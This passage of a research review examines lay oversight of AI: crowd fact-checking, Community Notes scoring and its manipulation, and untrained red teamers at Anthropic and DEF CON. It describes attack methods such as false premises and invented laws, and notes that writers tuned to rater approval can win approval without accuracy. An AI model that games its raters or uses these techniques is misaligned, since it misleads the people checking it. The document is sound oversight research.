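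The raters were American workers from the same marketplace as Allen's. Resnick and colleagues screened out the least attentive and least informed by requiring workers to pass a quiz on the instructions and correctly answer at least two of four political knowledge questions. Four journalists who had just finished a selective fellowship also rated all the articles. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers scored every panel, lay or professional, by how well it predicted the rating of one journalist who was not on it.

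| | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals and conservatives | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Lay raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Lay raters needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Lay raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

About 15 laypeople who searched for evidence therefore did as well as three journalists, while even 54 laypeople who did no research could not match two journalists. Adding more people cannot make up for a lack of information, because people who know only what the article says tend to make the same errors about it.

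The limits of averaging can be worked out from the published correlations. Suppose two lay raters' judgments have a correlation of *r* with each other, and each has a correlation of *c* with a journalist's. The average of *k* lay raters then has a correlation with the journalist of

*c*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Among people who searched, *c* was 0.52 and *r* was 0.47. With 18 raters the formula gives 0.74, which is what Resnick and colleagues found. As *k* grows without limit, the result approaches *c*/√*r*, or about 0.76. The same formula suggests that four or five journalists would do as well as an unlimited crowd, and a larger panel would do better. Part of the crowd's error evidently comes from its group offset.

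Liberals and conservatives came closest to agreeing when participants shared links, but those panels were less accurate than panels whose members searched individually. Resnick and colleagues suspect that looking at the same few links led people to make the same mistakes. Agreement within a crowd is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, because people who make the same mistake also agree.

Panels did less well on politics. On the 109 political articles in Allen's collection, about 15 people who had searched could match two journalists, but even all 54 together could not match three. Across all the articles, 18 liberals who had searched did better than three journalists, while 18 conservatives could match one journalist but not two. This difference may reflect bias or weaker knowledge among the conservatives, or a liberal leaning among the journalists. The experiment cannot separate these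 explanations, because its only measure of truth was the journalists' ratings.

Some of the benefit of searching may have come from who stayed in the study. The researchers had to assign 2,185 people to the searching condition to get 622 who qualified, compared with 1,530 for reading alone, so the searchers may have been more diligent. Laypeople and journalists also rated the articles weeks or months after publication, when a web search could turn up a professional fact-check of the same story. In that case, the crowd was partly repeating the professionals' work. Searching doesn't reliably help in other settings. Recchia and colleagues found that freelancers' research made them more confident in a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

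### How Community Notes decides what to publish

These studies paid people to rate articles that someone else had chosen. On the social network X, formerly Twitter, volunteers choose what to check through a program that began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 and was later renamed Community Notes. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022) compared the volunteers with experts on 11,900 early tweets and found that the two groups chose different things to check and used different sources. The volunteers worked faster and at a larger scale. They are laypeople in that they need no expertise, but they select themselves, and regular contributors get a lot of practice.

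A contributor who sees a misleading post writes a short note with a link to a source. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A program uses all these ratings to estimate how helpful each note is. According to X, a note appears publicly under the post if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

A simple average would not do this, because a note could win by pleasing whichever side had more raters. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain the formula that X uses to predict the rating that rater *u* gives note *n*:

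predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the general tendency of all raters to find notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *f*ₙ. If both have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating is higher. The note's own helpfulness, after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoint, is *i*ₙ. The program finds the values that best fit the ratings, without any labels for who is liberal or conservative, and the resulting viewpoints line up closely with politics.

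For example, suppose *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.3 for everyone, and viewpoint is −0.8 for left-leaning raters and +0.8 for right-leaning raters. Two notes each have hundreds of ratings, 80% of them from left-leaning raters.

| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Overall average | Helpfulness *i*ₙ | Viewpoint *f*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.625 |
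| Note B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0 |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 from the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 from the right. It attributes most of the left's enthusiasm to viewpoint. Note B has a lower overall average but a much higher helpfulness score.

A note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 to be published, so Note B passes and Note A fails both tests. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) confirms that the main scoring program still uses these thresholds, along with several smaller conditions. Since late 2025, X has also used a second program that can publish notes with fewer ratings. A note's status can change for two weeks after the note is written, then becomes permanent.

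The score measures agreement across viewpoints, not truth, so a false note that appeals to both sides can pass and a true one that offends one side can fail. Still, notes seem highly accurate on at least one subject. X's engineers cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% were entirely accurate. But the volunteers often build on fact-checks published by professionals. *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that community efforts are valuable but cannot replace professional fact-checkers.

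### Notes that arrive late or never appear

Laprevotte says that only 9% of the notes contributors write are published, and that these appear an average of 26 hours after the post, when most people who will ever see the post have already seen it. Truong and colleagues cite research which found that when a misleading post had an accurate note, users were never shown the note in 74% of cases.

A note can fail because people disagree about it or because too few people rate it. X's program deliberately lowers the score of a note with few ratings, so that a handful of enthusiasts can't publish one. Laprevotte works out the size of this penalty. If a note has *k* ratings, and *m* is the helpfulness that those ratings show on average after allowing for generosity and viewpoint, its score is approximately

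*i*ₙ = *m* × *k*/(*k* + 9)

In effect, every note starts with nine extra ratings that give it no credit. Note B in the example had an *m* of 0.45. With ten ratings, its score would be 0.24, and it would need about 72 ratings to reach 0.40. A note with ten ratings can pass only if its *m* is at least 0.76.

Many notes never receive the ratings they need. Laprevotte looked at undecided notes that failed only on the helpfulness score and found that about a third would have been published if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

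Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. On past data, this would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. To judge the extra notes, Laprevotte used ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random, since people who choose what to rate often have a stake in the subject. Of these ratings, 85.8% were favourable for the extra notes, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's system would have published and 90.8% for all the notes X published. So the present system holds back many notes that people would rate as useful, although these ratings don't confirm that the notes are true.

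### AI writes the notes and people rate them

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which contributors rate like any others, making this a very large case of lay oversight of AI. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts in the first seven months, or 7.4% of all notes. Contributors rated 18.0% of the AI notes helpful enough to publish, more than double the rate for notes by people.

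In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and ran it for three months. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. The contributors could see from labels which notes came from AI.

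Only 13% of the AI notes were published, compared with 18% of the human ones. This seems to contradict R Street's figures because R Street compared AI notes with human notes on any post, including obscure posts whose notes hardly anyone rates, while Li and Bakker's human notes were on posts that users had already flagged. The AI could not start until enough users had flagged a post, so people usually wrote their notes first. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and the scoring program penalises notes with few ratings.

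Individual ratings allow a fairer comparison. Li and Bakker estimate that, on the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 16% of the time, and the human note 13%. Raters therefore liked the AI notes at least as much as the human notes, but the difference was small.

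Contributors can also tick reasons for a rating. When they liked a note, they were more likely to credit it with good sources if an AI had written it (58% against 51% for human notes). When they had reservations, they were less likely to call an AI note argumentative or biased (15% against 22%) and more likely to say that no note was needed (37% against 26%), often because the AI had taken a joke literally. They called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often (24% and 23%). So the AI's advantage came from sourcing and tone, and there was no sign that raters found its notes more accurate. Li and Bakker did not check the notes' accuracy independently, and raters could have missed errors in notes that were neutrally worded and linked to sources such as Reuters.

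### A writer trained on the raters' approval

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published notes in June 2026, while using only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a published note, 42% had notes proposed only by AI writers and 30% had notes proposed only by people, so people still covered many posts that the AI writers missed.

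The company trained one of the writing models on what contributors had found helpful. For each post, the system produces several drafts and uses a scoring model to pick the best. Another model, also trained on past notes, predicts whether contributors will approve of the draft and blocks it if approval seems unlikely. Other checks compare the draft with recent failures and test whether the cited pages support it. Once the note is up, another program monitors its ratings and may delete it after as few as three ratings if it seems bound to fail.

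People still decide which notes appear, but they choose among notes that software has already selected to win their approval. This is much like RLHF, and it carries the risk that Wen and colleagues described, that approval rises without the answers becoming more accurate. Miller and colleagues show that the notes succeed with raters quickly and efficiently, but their figures on publication, views and ratings don't measure whether the notes are true. Raters can, however, open the source and check whether it supports the note, a protection that Wen's evaluators partly lacked.

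X is also testing collaborative notes, a closer partnership between AI and contributors. When users flag a post, an AI drafts a note, which contributors then rate (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

### Organised attempts to sink a note

Volunteers who choose what to rate can also coordinate their ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes how an account called Shadow of Ezra posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting it reached helpful status after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The appeal may not have caused this, since notes often change status. But researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other cases in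 which this channel or a related one urged subscribers to rate notes.

Truong and colleagues studied how much damage such campaigns could do by running X's published program on simulated ratings. They knew each note's true helpfulness, so they could see which good notes the program failed to publish. Some simulated raters marked down any note that seemed good enough to publish. X's filter, which removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions, worked while these saboteurs were rare. When they made up about 12% of raters and behaved this way consistently, they shifted the final decisions so far towards their own ratings that the filter no longer removed them. After that point, the program published no truly helpful notes.

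Real saboteurs would probably find it harder to reach 12% of all raters, since they would also have to mark down good notes on every subject. But a campaign against one kind of note needs far fewer people to spoil those notes. Truong and colleagues found more broadly that 5% to 20% of raters can suppress the notes they target. In the simulation, the program also rejected over 40% of helpful notes even when everyone was honest, once raters were as thinly spread as they are on X.

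In Laprevotte's tests, a proposed rule that made notes on X harder to suppress also made them easier to promote. A single established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted under the present system, but only 5.6% under the proposed rule. Five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published under the rule, up from 4.0% without it. Someone in a group trying to promote a note can also pretend to hold the opposite viewpoint for a while, so that the program later wrongly counts the group's votes as agreement between opposing sides.

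Paid panels are much less exposed to this kind of attack. Allen and colleagues point out that if the organiser assigns items at random, attackers can't choose what to rate and would have to be invited in large numbers to have any effect. A developer who uses lay raters to check AI outputs can easily assign items this way, but a public website that relies on volunteers mostly can't.

### From news stories to AI reasoning

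A crowd's success in checking news depends on outside evidence that a reader of AI reasoning may not have. Someone who doubts a story about a vaccine can look it up, and in Resnick and colleagues' experiment, searching raised lay panels to the level of three journalists. Readers can also look up many claims in an AI's argument, such as a quotation, a date or the contents of a law. But if the argument is new, they can't look up whether its conclusion follows from its premises. They then resemble the panel that only read the article, which did not match two journalists even with 54 members.

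Pooling readers' judgments could still help a great deal with some errors. Park and colleagues measured how often a single lay reader flags each kind of reasoning. From those rates, one can calculate what 25 readers would do if they judged independently and every example of an error were equally easy to spot.

| Reasoning | One reader flags it | At least 13 of 25 flag it | At least 8 of 25 flag it |
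|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | almost never | 3% |
| Contains an omission | 39.4% | 14% | 83% |
| Contains a contradiction | 69.0% | 98% | almost always |

A majority vote would make the crowd worse than one reader at catching omissions, because most people miss them. Requiring only eight flags would catch most omissions and still raise few false alarms. A majority therefore shouldn't be the default cut-off when the aim is to find errors.

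The calculation is optimistic because some omissions are surely harder to notice than others. At the other extreme, everyone might spot the same 39% of the omissions and miss the rest, so 25 readers would catch no more than one. We can't tell from Park and colleagues' averages which extreme is closer to the truth. Pooling helped Levy and colleagues' readers only a little, which suggests that they made many of the same errors.

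Errors are especially likely to be shared when every rater reads the same text from the same model. An invented statistic is equally convincing to everyone who lacks the knowledge to question it. In one condition of Wen and colleagues' story experiment, people evaluating the trained model were right only about 41% of the time, so a majority vote would have been less accurate still, even if their errors were independent. Raters who turn to an AI for help may repeat the same error. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human-written notes linked to Grok, the AI model built into X, and Li and Bakker's own AI writer also used Grok for research.

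The Community Notes formula would not correct this kind of mistake. It discounts support that comes from one side of a political divide, but a flaw in a proof or a tax calculation isn't partisan. If liberals and conservatives all miss it, the formula counts their support as broad agreement and gives the argument a high score.

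## What do untrained people find when they try to make models misbehave?

Red teaming can succeed even if only one person notices a fault, whereas a majority vote fails when most people make the same mistake. If 300 people search independently and each has a 1% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But if finding the fault takes knowledge that nobody in the group has, each person's chance is zero, and adding more people who lack that knowledge doesn't help.

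A red teamer has to provoke a failure, recognise it and judge how serious it is. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to provoke one. An insult may be easy to recognise as a failure, but recognising a false statement about tax law may take some knowledge. Seriousness can be harder still to judge. If a model gives a recipe for a poison, a layperson can see that the model should have refused, but only someone who knows chemistry can tell whether the recipe would work.

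### Crowdworkers against early assistants

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic, with models far weaker than today's. The company paid 324 people in the United States, nearly all from Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, to make an AI assistant "behave badly". The researchers did not select them for expertise, so they were fairly close to laypeople, although about two-thirds of those who answered a survey had a college degree, twice the national share.

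The workers chose their own topics. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers let them decide what "harmful" meant.

The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated roughly 35% of them successful. In a sample that other workers sorted by topic, the most common aims were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Attempts to get unethical advice succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler than the others.

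The total makes the search look broader than it was. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them got through more paid tasks quickly by reusing one sentence with a few words changed. Nobody tested whether the assistant would write harmful software, although its training had included computer code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, also found successful types of attack that were missing from the workers' data.

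Still, the workers' choices between replies were useful. Anthropic used them to train a model that scored replies for harm, then had one version of the assistant generate 16 replies and keep the two scored least harmful. Workers did not know which version they were attacking, and they reported much less success against this one. The researchers thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive. Even so, untrained people's judgments of harm were consistent enough to make a model harder for similar people to attack, although the workers were given no definition of harm.

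### Agreeing on whether an attack worked

Individual judgments were much less consistent. Three other workers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rated the attack on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement between the attacker and these reviewers with Fleiss's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If people called 35% of attacks successful, two of them would agree about 55% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they agreed about 77% of the time.

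Professionals have not settled what counts as a successful attack either. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often took their criteria from earlier datasets or software without stating them. It also applied eight ways of evaluating harm to the same model outputs. The choice of method changed the measured success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked safer. Some of the disagreement among Anthropic's workers therefore probably reflects an unclear question rather than their lack of training.

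Clearer instructions would not have been enough for some attacks, though. Workers asked the assistant how to make bombs and illegal drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues doubted that the workers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to assess the answers. Workers could have given a confident but useless recipe the same rating as a dangerous one. The researchers suggested letting workers flag attacks that need expert assessment, or asking specialist organisations to test those subjects.

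### A public contest at a hacker convention

In August 2023, the organisers of a contest at DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, invited people to try 21 tasks on eight companies' models. The organisers' summary, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, reports 2,244 participants, 164,208 messages and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and graders accepted 2,702 as successful.

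ITPro Today gives success rates for some of the tasks, taken from the transparency report on the event.

| What participants tried to get from the model | Share of submissions accepted |
|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | 76% |
| A made-up place presented as real | 61% |
| False information about US law | 45% |
| Unequal answers caused by overcorrecting for a minority group | 40% |
| A statement that one group of people is worth less than others | 24% |
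| An excuse for human rights violations | 20% |

Participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had made a model fail, so these percentages show how often a grader agreed with them, not how often attempts succeeded. Across all the tasks, only about 15% of conversations led to an accepted submission.

A 20% rate at the bottom of the table could mean that the models rarely excused abuses, or that participants often mistook a cautious answer for an excuse. We can't tell which from the published rates. A wrong sum is easy to confirm with a calculator, and the organisers also made many of the factual tasks easy to judge by requiring that the false information be verifiable on Wikipedia. Lay participants would probably do worse on questions that an encyclopedia can't answer.

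People also spent their effort unevenly. They held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number, but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights, which could affect how someone votes or files taxes. The credit card task has a clear and satisfying end. Volunteers who choose their own tasks may leave important ones almost untouched.

### Failures that look like ordinary use

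Elaborate tricks worked badly at the contest. One well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question that contained a mistake worked better. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one participant asked how its being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, the chatbot described the country's large iron reserves.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the transparency report's main findings. These include a warning that innocent users can also steer a model towards a false answer, when they mention what they think in conversation and its reply agrees with them.

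So laypeople need no special skill to provoke this failure, and they probably do it often. But they can recognise it only if they know the premise is false. The contestant presumably knew that Qatar is not a major iron producer. Someone who thought it was would have received the same answer and seen nothing wrong.

### How close the contestants were to the public

The contest was open to the public as well as hackers, but most people who travel to a hacking convention are unusually interested in breaking systems. The organisers widened the group by flying in 220 students from 18 states, about a tenth of the participants. Many contestants were probably laypeople in law or economics who had never evaluated an AI system, but they may have had plenty of practice getting around computer restrictions.

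The results are therefore better evidence about curious, technically confident people than about the public. They are even weaker evidence about any particular model, because the eight systems had very different safeguards and the released data do not identify which company's model produced each answer.

### From a single failure to a documented flaw

In the following year's contest, participants had the harder task of showing that a single system, the language model OLMo with its accompanying safety filter, did not behave as its documentation said it would. One bad answer was usually not enough, because a language model's answers vary and its makers expect some failures. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants prepared 200 reports.

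Colin Shea-Blymyer, who took part, gives an example in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Suppose that, according to its documentation, a model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minorities. A model that refuses exactly 95% still has a 64% chance of answering at least one of 20 such questions (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Five or more answers out of 20 would be much better evidence that the model refuses less often than documented, since that would happen only about 0.3% of the time at a 95% refusal rate. These figures assume that the questions are typical, but red teamers usually pick questions that seem likely to work.

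The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed only one example of a known kind of failure. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single examples. After several discussions with them, he produced more systematic evidence and eventually earned $2,350 of the $7,400 the organisers paid out. McGregor and colleagues say several others also learned to write good reports over the two days, with a lot of individual feedback.

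Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single report by asking the model for help with laws he had made up. He had first tried common misunderstandings of real law, but he had to read every answer closely to see whether it was wrong. Any summary of an invented law had to be false, so he could recognise the failure without being a lawyer. He submitted eight questions, and the judges asked for 20. His final report led the developers to add a warning about professional advice to the documentation.

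He needed some judgment about risk to choose the topic, and he had it as a researcher at a centre that studies AI. He remembered a lawyer who got into trouble by using ChatGPT for legal research. Many laypeople could have made up a law, but fewer would have known that a false summary of it was worth reporting.

### What the reports cost the experts

A developer can replay a reported attack to see whether the model misbehaves again, but that doesn't show whether the behaviour matters. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. Their judges included researchers in AI safety, computer security and law, but still had to look up things like whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. The data in some reports did not support their conclusions. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) says the judges worked nonstop through the weekend.

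The judges could manage the work partly because the participants were so alike. Most tried to get past the safety filter, so the judges kept seeing the same kinds of claim. Reports from a broader public would probably cover more subjects and need a wider range of experts. Even with this group, the judges had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean, so on the second day the organisers accepted only reports in English.

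That rule saved time but excluded failures that English speakers might never see. Singapore's government has taken the opposite approach. Its first exercise brought together participants from nine Asian countries to test models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

### People who know the insult

For stereotypes, the relevant expertise may come from having been stereotyped. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Google DeepMind with 225 red teamers and 286 people who rated the resulting conversations, and some people did both jobs. In half the attacks meant to make the model insult or stereotype a group, the red teamer belonged to that group.

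Members of the group were no better than outsiders at provoking a failure. But when they rated the conversations, they said the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, but its more detailed figures are much closer to 39%.) The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but could be chance for stereotypes (44% against 41%).

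Members of the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. There is no answer key for offence, so raters who object more often are not necessarily more accurate. But the people a remark targets have a good claim to be heard on whether it is offensive, and a majority vote could override their view. For medical topics, Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals do the rating.

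### What lived experience added, and what it cost

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Many South Koreans look down on such universities, and the prejudice can affect hiring, friendships and marriage. The participants had experienced this prejudice but were not AI evaluators. After a 20-minute introduction, they spent 45 minutes trying to make a familiar chatbot, usually ChatGPT, express it.

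Untrained participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Most struggled until their first success and then improved quickly. They based their attempts on their own experiences or fears. One private tutor had heard that parents in a certain area usually wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he had the model imagine what such a parent would say after interviewing someone like him.

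Participants' experience also affected what they noticed. They often objected when the model treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the person facing it to work harder to overcome it. They thought this advice presented an injustice as the victim's problem, though an outsider might consider it realistic or even kind.

Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, so the study doesn't show that other people would have missed these failures. The participants also judged their own attempts, so the 52 successes are self-reported. Weidinger and colleagues' results suggest that lived experience helps more with recognising this kind of harm than with provoking it, although their participants followed fairly detailed instructions, which may have limited how much they used their personal knowledge.

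Participants' distress rose sharply during the work, by about 1.1 standard deviations, and they became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities. Their regard for their own group fell, but their individual self-esteem did not measurably change. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of their reactions. One participant said of the model's answers that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from so many people's writing.

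The study had no control group doing an equally demanding task, so tiredness could explain some of the distress. It would not easily explain why people thought less of their group. The researchers also screened out seven applicants who seemed at risk of renewed trauma, so an exercise without screening could do more harm. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, generally enjoyed their work. They could choose subjects that didn't upset them, while Kim's participants had to provoke insults aimed at themselves.

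Many participants were also proud of helping to make AI safer for people like them, and 14 of the 20 said the session was too short. Some public exercises deliberately aim to benefit the people who take part. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes organising public participation partly to raise awareness of how generative AI can fail.

### How instructions limit the search

People mostly find the kinds of failure they look for. Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from their own exercise, Anthropic's, and the 2023 DEF CON contest, added a sample in which ordinary users of a chatbot had reported a bad response, and grouped them all by subject. The shares below come from their counts.

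| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | *STAR* | Reports from users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and malicious acts | 36% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Bias and hatred | 15% | 7% | 51% | 6% |
| Passwords and personal or financial data | 3% | 25% | less than 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | less than 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and images | less than 1% | less than 1% | none | 13% |

Anthropic asked red teamers to elicit harmful statements and got many conversations about crime. One DEF CON task was to extract a hidden credit card number, and *STAR* told many of its red teamers to look for hate and stereotypes. Ordinary users complained mostly about other things. Their most common complaint was bad advice, which made up about 1% of each red-teaming exercise.

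The red teamers could not have found every problem that users reported, because the exercises used different models and did not let them upload files, which real users can sometimes do. A rare answer that helps a criminal may also matter more than many bad recommendations. Even so, the mismatch suggests that reports from everyday users, who are mostly untrained, could reveal many problems that organised red teaming misses.

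In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how organisers choose what to look for by reviewing 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human red teamers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from an open request to make the AI misbehave to a single named risk with detailed subcategories. Some defined harm carefully and others not at all. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a report of few failures is partly evidence about the instructions, and that an exercise can't rule out harms nobody was asked to look for.

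They also ran an experiment with AI attackers instead of human participants. They took instructions from five real exercises, including those run by Anthropic and by Kim and colleagues, and rewrote each to name different risks in more or less detail. An AI then used the resulting 45 sets of instructions to attack five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they did not. The rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without them.

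The effects of examples and definitions are uncertain even for AI attackers, because only five original sets of instructions included them and those sets also differed in other ways. The researchers did deliberately vary the type of risk, and changing it typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

People may respond to examples differently from AI attackers, which can keep producing variations on a good one. A person might copy the example and stop looking for anything else. Kim's participants kept the sample prompts open throughout the session and called them helpful, but wanted examples closer to their own situation. An experiment that gave different instructions to randomly chosen laypeople would show which effects carry over from AI attackers to people.

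The people who write the instructions have blind spots too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets. Their ideas of risk often overlooked who would use the model and in what setting. Laypeople can correct this only if they have some say in choosing their tasks, or at least a way to report failures outside them.

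### Laypeople against experts on the same system

There seems to be no published experiment that gives laypeople and experts the same system, time and instructions and compares what they find. Recent public competitions don't provide this comparison, because entrants choose to take part and the most skilled tend to dominate. In a contest that the company Gray Swan ran with AISI, the top five entrants each made 924 successful attacks, and the company described the leaders as some of the world's top AI red teamers. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) received 42,329 attacks from 320 participants, an average of about 132 each, far more than a casual user would make.

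NIST, the US standards agency, therefore describes such competitions as showing what dedicated adversaries can find. It also reports that attacks that beat well-defended models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. This is a reason for caution about older results from untrained people. Anthropic's crowdworkers often succeeded against the models of 2022, but they might fail against a current one.

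The closest thing to a comparison is Anthropic's informal test, in which staff found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. The staff knew how the company had built the model, but Ganguli and colleagues don't say how long the staff spent or how many of their attempts failed. Kim and colleagues cite another exercise, in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. Both cases suggest that people with different kinds of knowledge find different faults, but neither shows what laypeople could have found with the same time and instructions.

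A fair experiment would therefore have to measure more than the number of successful attacks, because a hundred versions of one trick are less useful to a developer than two unrelated faults. Specialists who did not know who had made each attack could remove the duplicates, rate the severity of each remaining fault, and count the faults that only one group had found. Laypeople might be worth including even if they found fewer serious faults, provided some of theirs were new.

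Automated attackers make that last count more important. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) substantially outperformed human red teamers at writing attacks for situations people had already set up. But its developers note that people may still think of situations or kinds of attack that it would not.

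## What kinds of help make lay checking more reliable?

Unlike red teamers, who can look for faults wherever they like, someone checking an answer has to find the fault in whatever the model has written, which may run to a hundred steps. Attempts to help checkers have had mixed results. Giving people arguments for both answers may have made them slightly harder to mislead, giving them a list of questions to research made them no more accurate, and searching for evidence greatly improved crowds' ratings of news stories. Fok and Weld (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, argue that an AI's help improves people's decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify. Help can do this by showing people where to look, making each check smaller, or giving them a test that doesn't depend on following the argument.

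### Criticism from another model

A reader who doesn't know what an answer should contain may still recognise a gap when someone points it out. Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by showing human raters a model's criticisms of answers such as summaries. The raters were not strictly laypeople. The model had learned from the work of the same pool of raters, so they probably had practice at finding flaws.

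Raters who saw the model's criticisms reported more flaws and took only slightly longer. The biggest increase was in minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws they found also rose. By type, the biggest increase was in omissions, which were also what Park and colleagues' readers noticed least. Model criticisms may therefore help most with the flaws that lay readers are most likely to miss.

A longer list of flaws doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Raters edited only 15% of the criticisms they adopted from the model, which could mean that the criticisms were good or that the raters trusted them too readily. They also rated the answers lower, which is an improvement only if the answers deserved lower ratings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that AI critics have helped people find flaws in code and summaries but sometimes invent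 problems. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers that seemed convincing.

The break-even formula shows how much harm invented problems can do. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of a model's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. Someone who accepts every objection has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 30%, so overruling the model helps only if it is right less than about 73% of the time. If the person instead checks each objection, and accepts 90% of those against wrong answers but only half of those against right ones, the detection rate falls to 72%, the false alarm rate falls to 15%, and the limit rises to about 83%. In this example the person finds no errors that the critic missed, and helps only by rejecting bad objections.

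### Objections that a layperson can turn down

Some objections are harder to check than others. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), people and two AI models used screenshots to look for defects in a program's interface. The models' false-positive rates were 17% and 18%, while the human inspectors' ranged from 0% to 14%. Some of the models' false reports were about supposedly misaligned labels, which anyone could dismiss by looking at the screenshot. In others, the models claimed that the program failed to give feedback or check what users typed. A screenshot can't show that, so a layperson would have to try the program.

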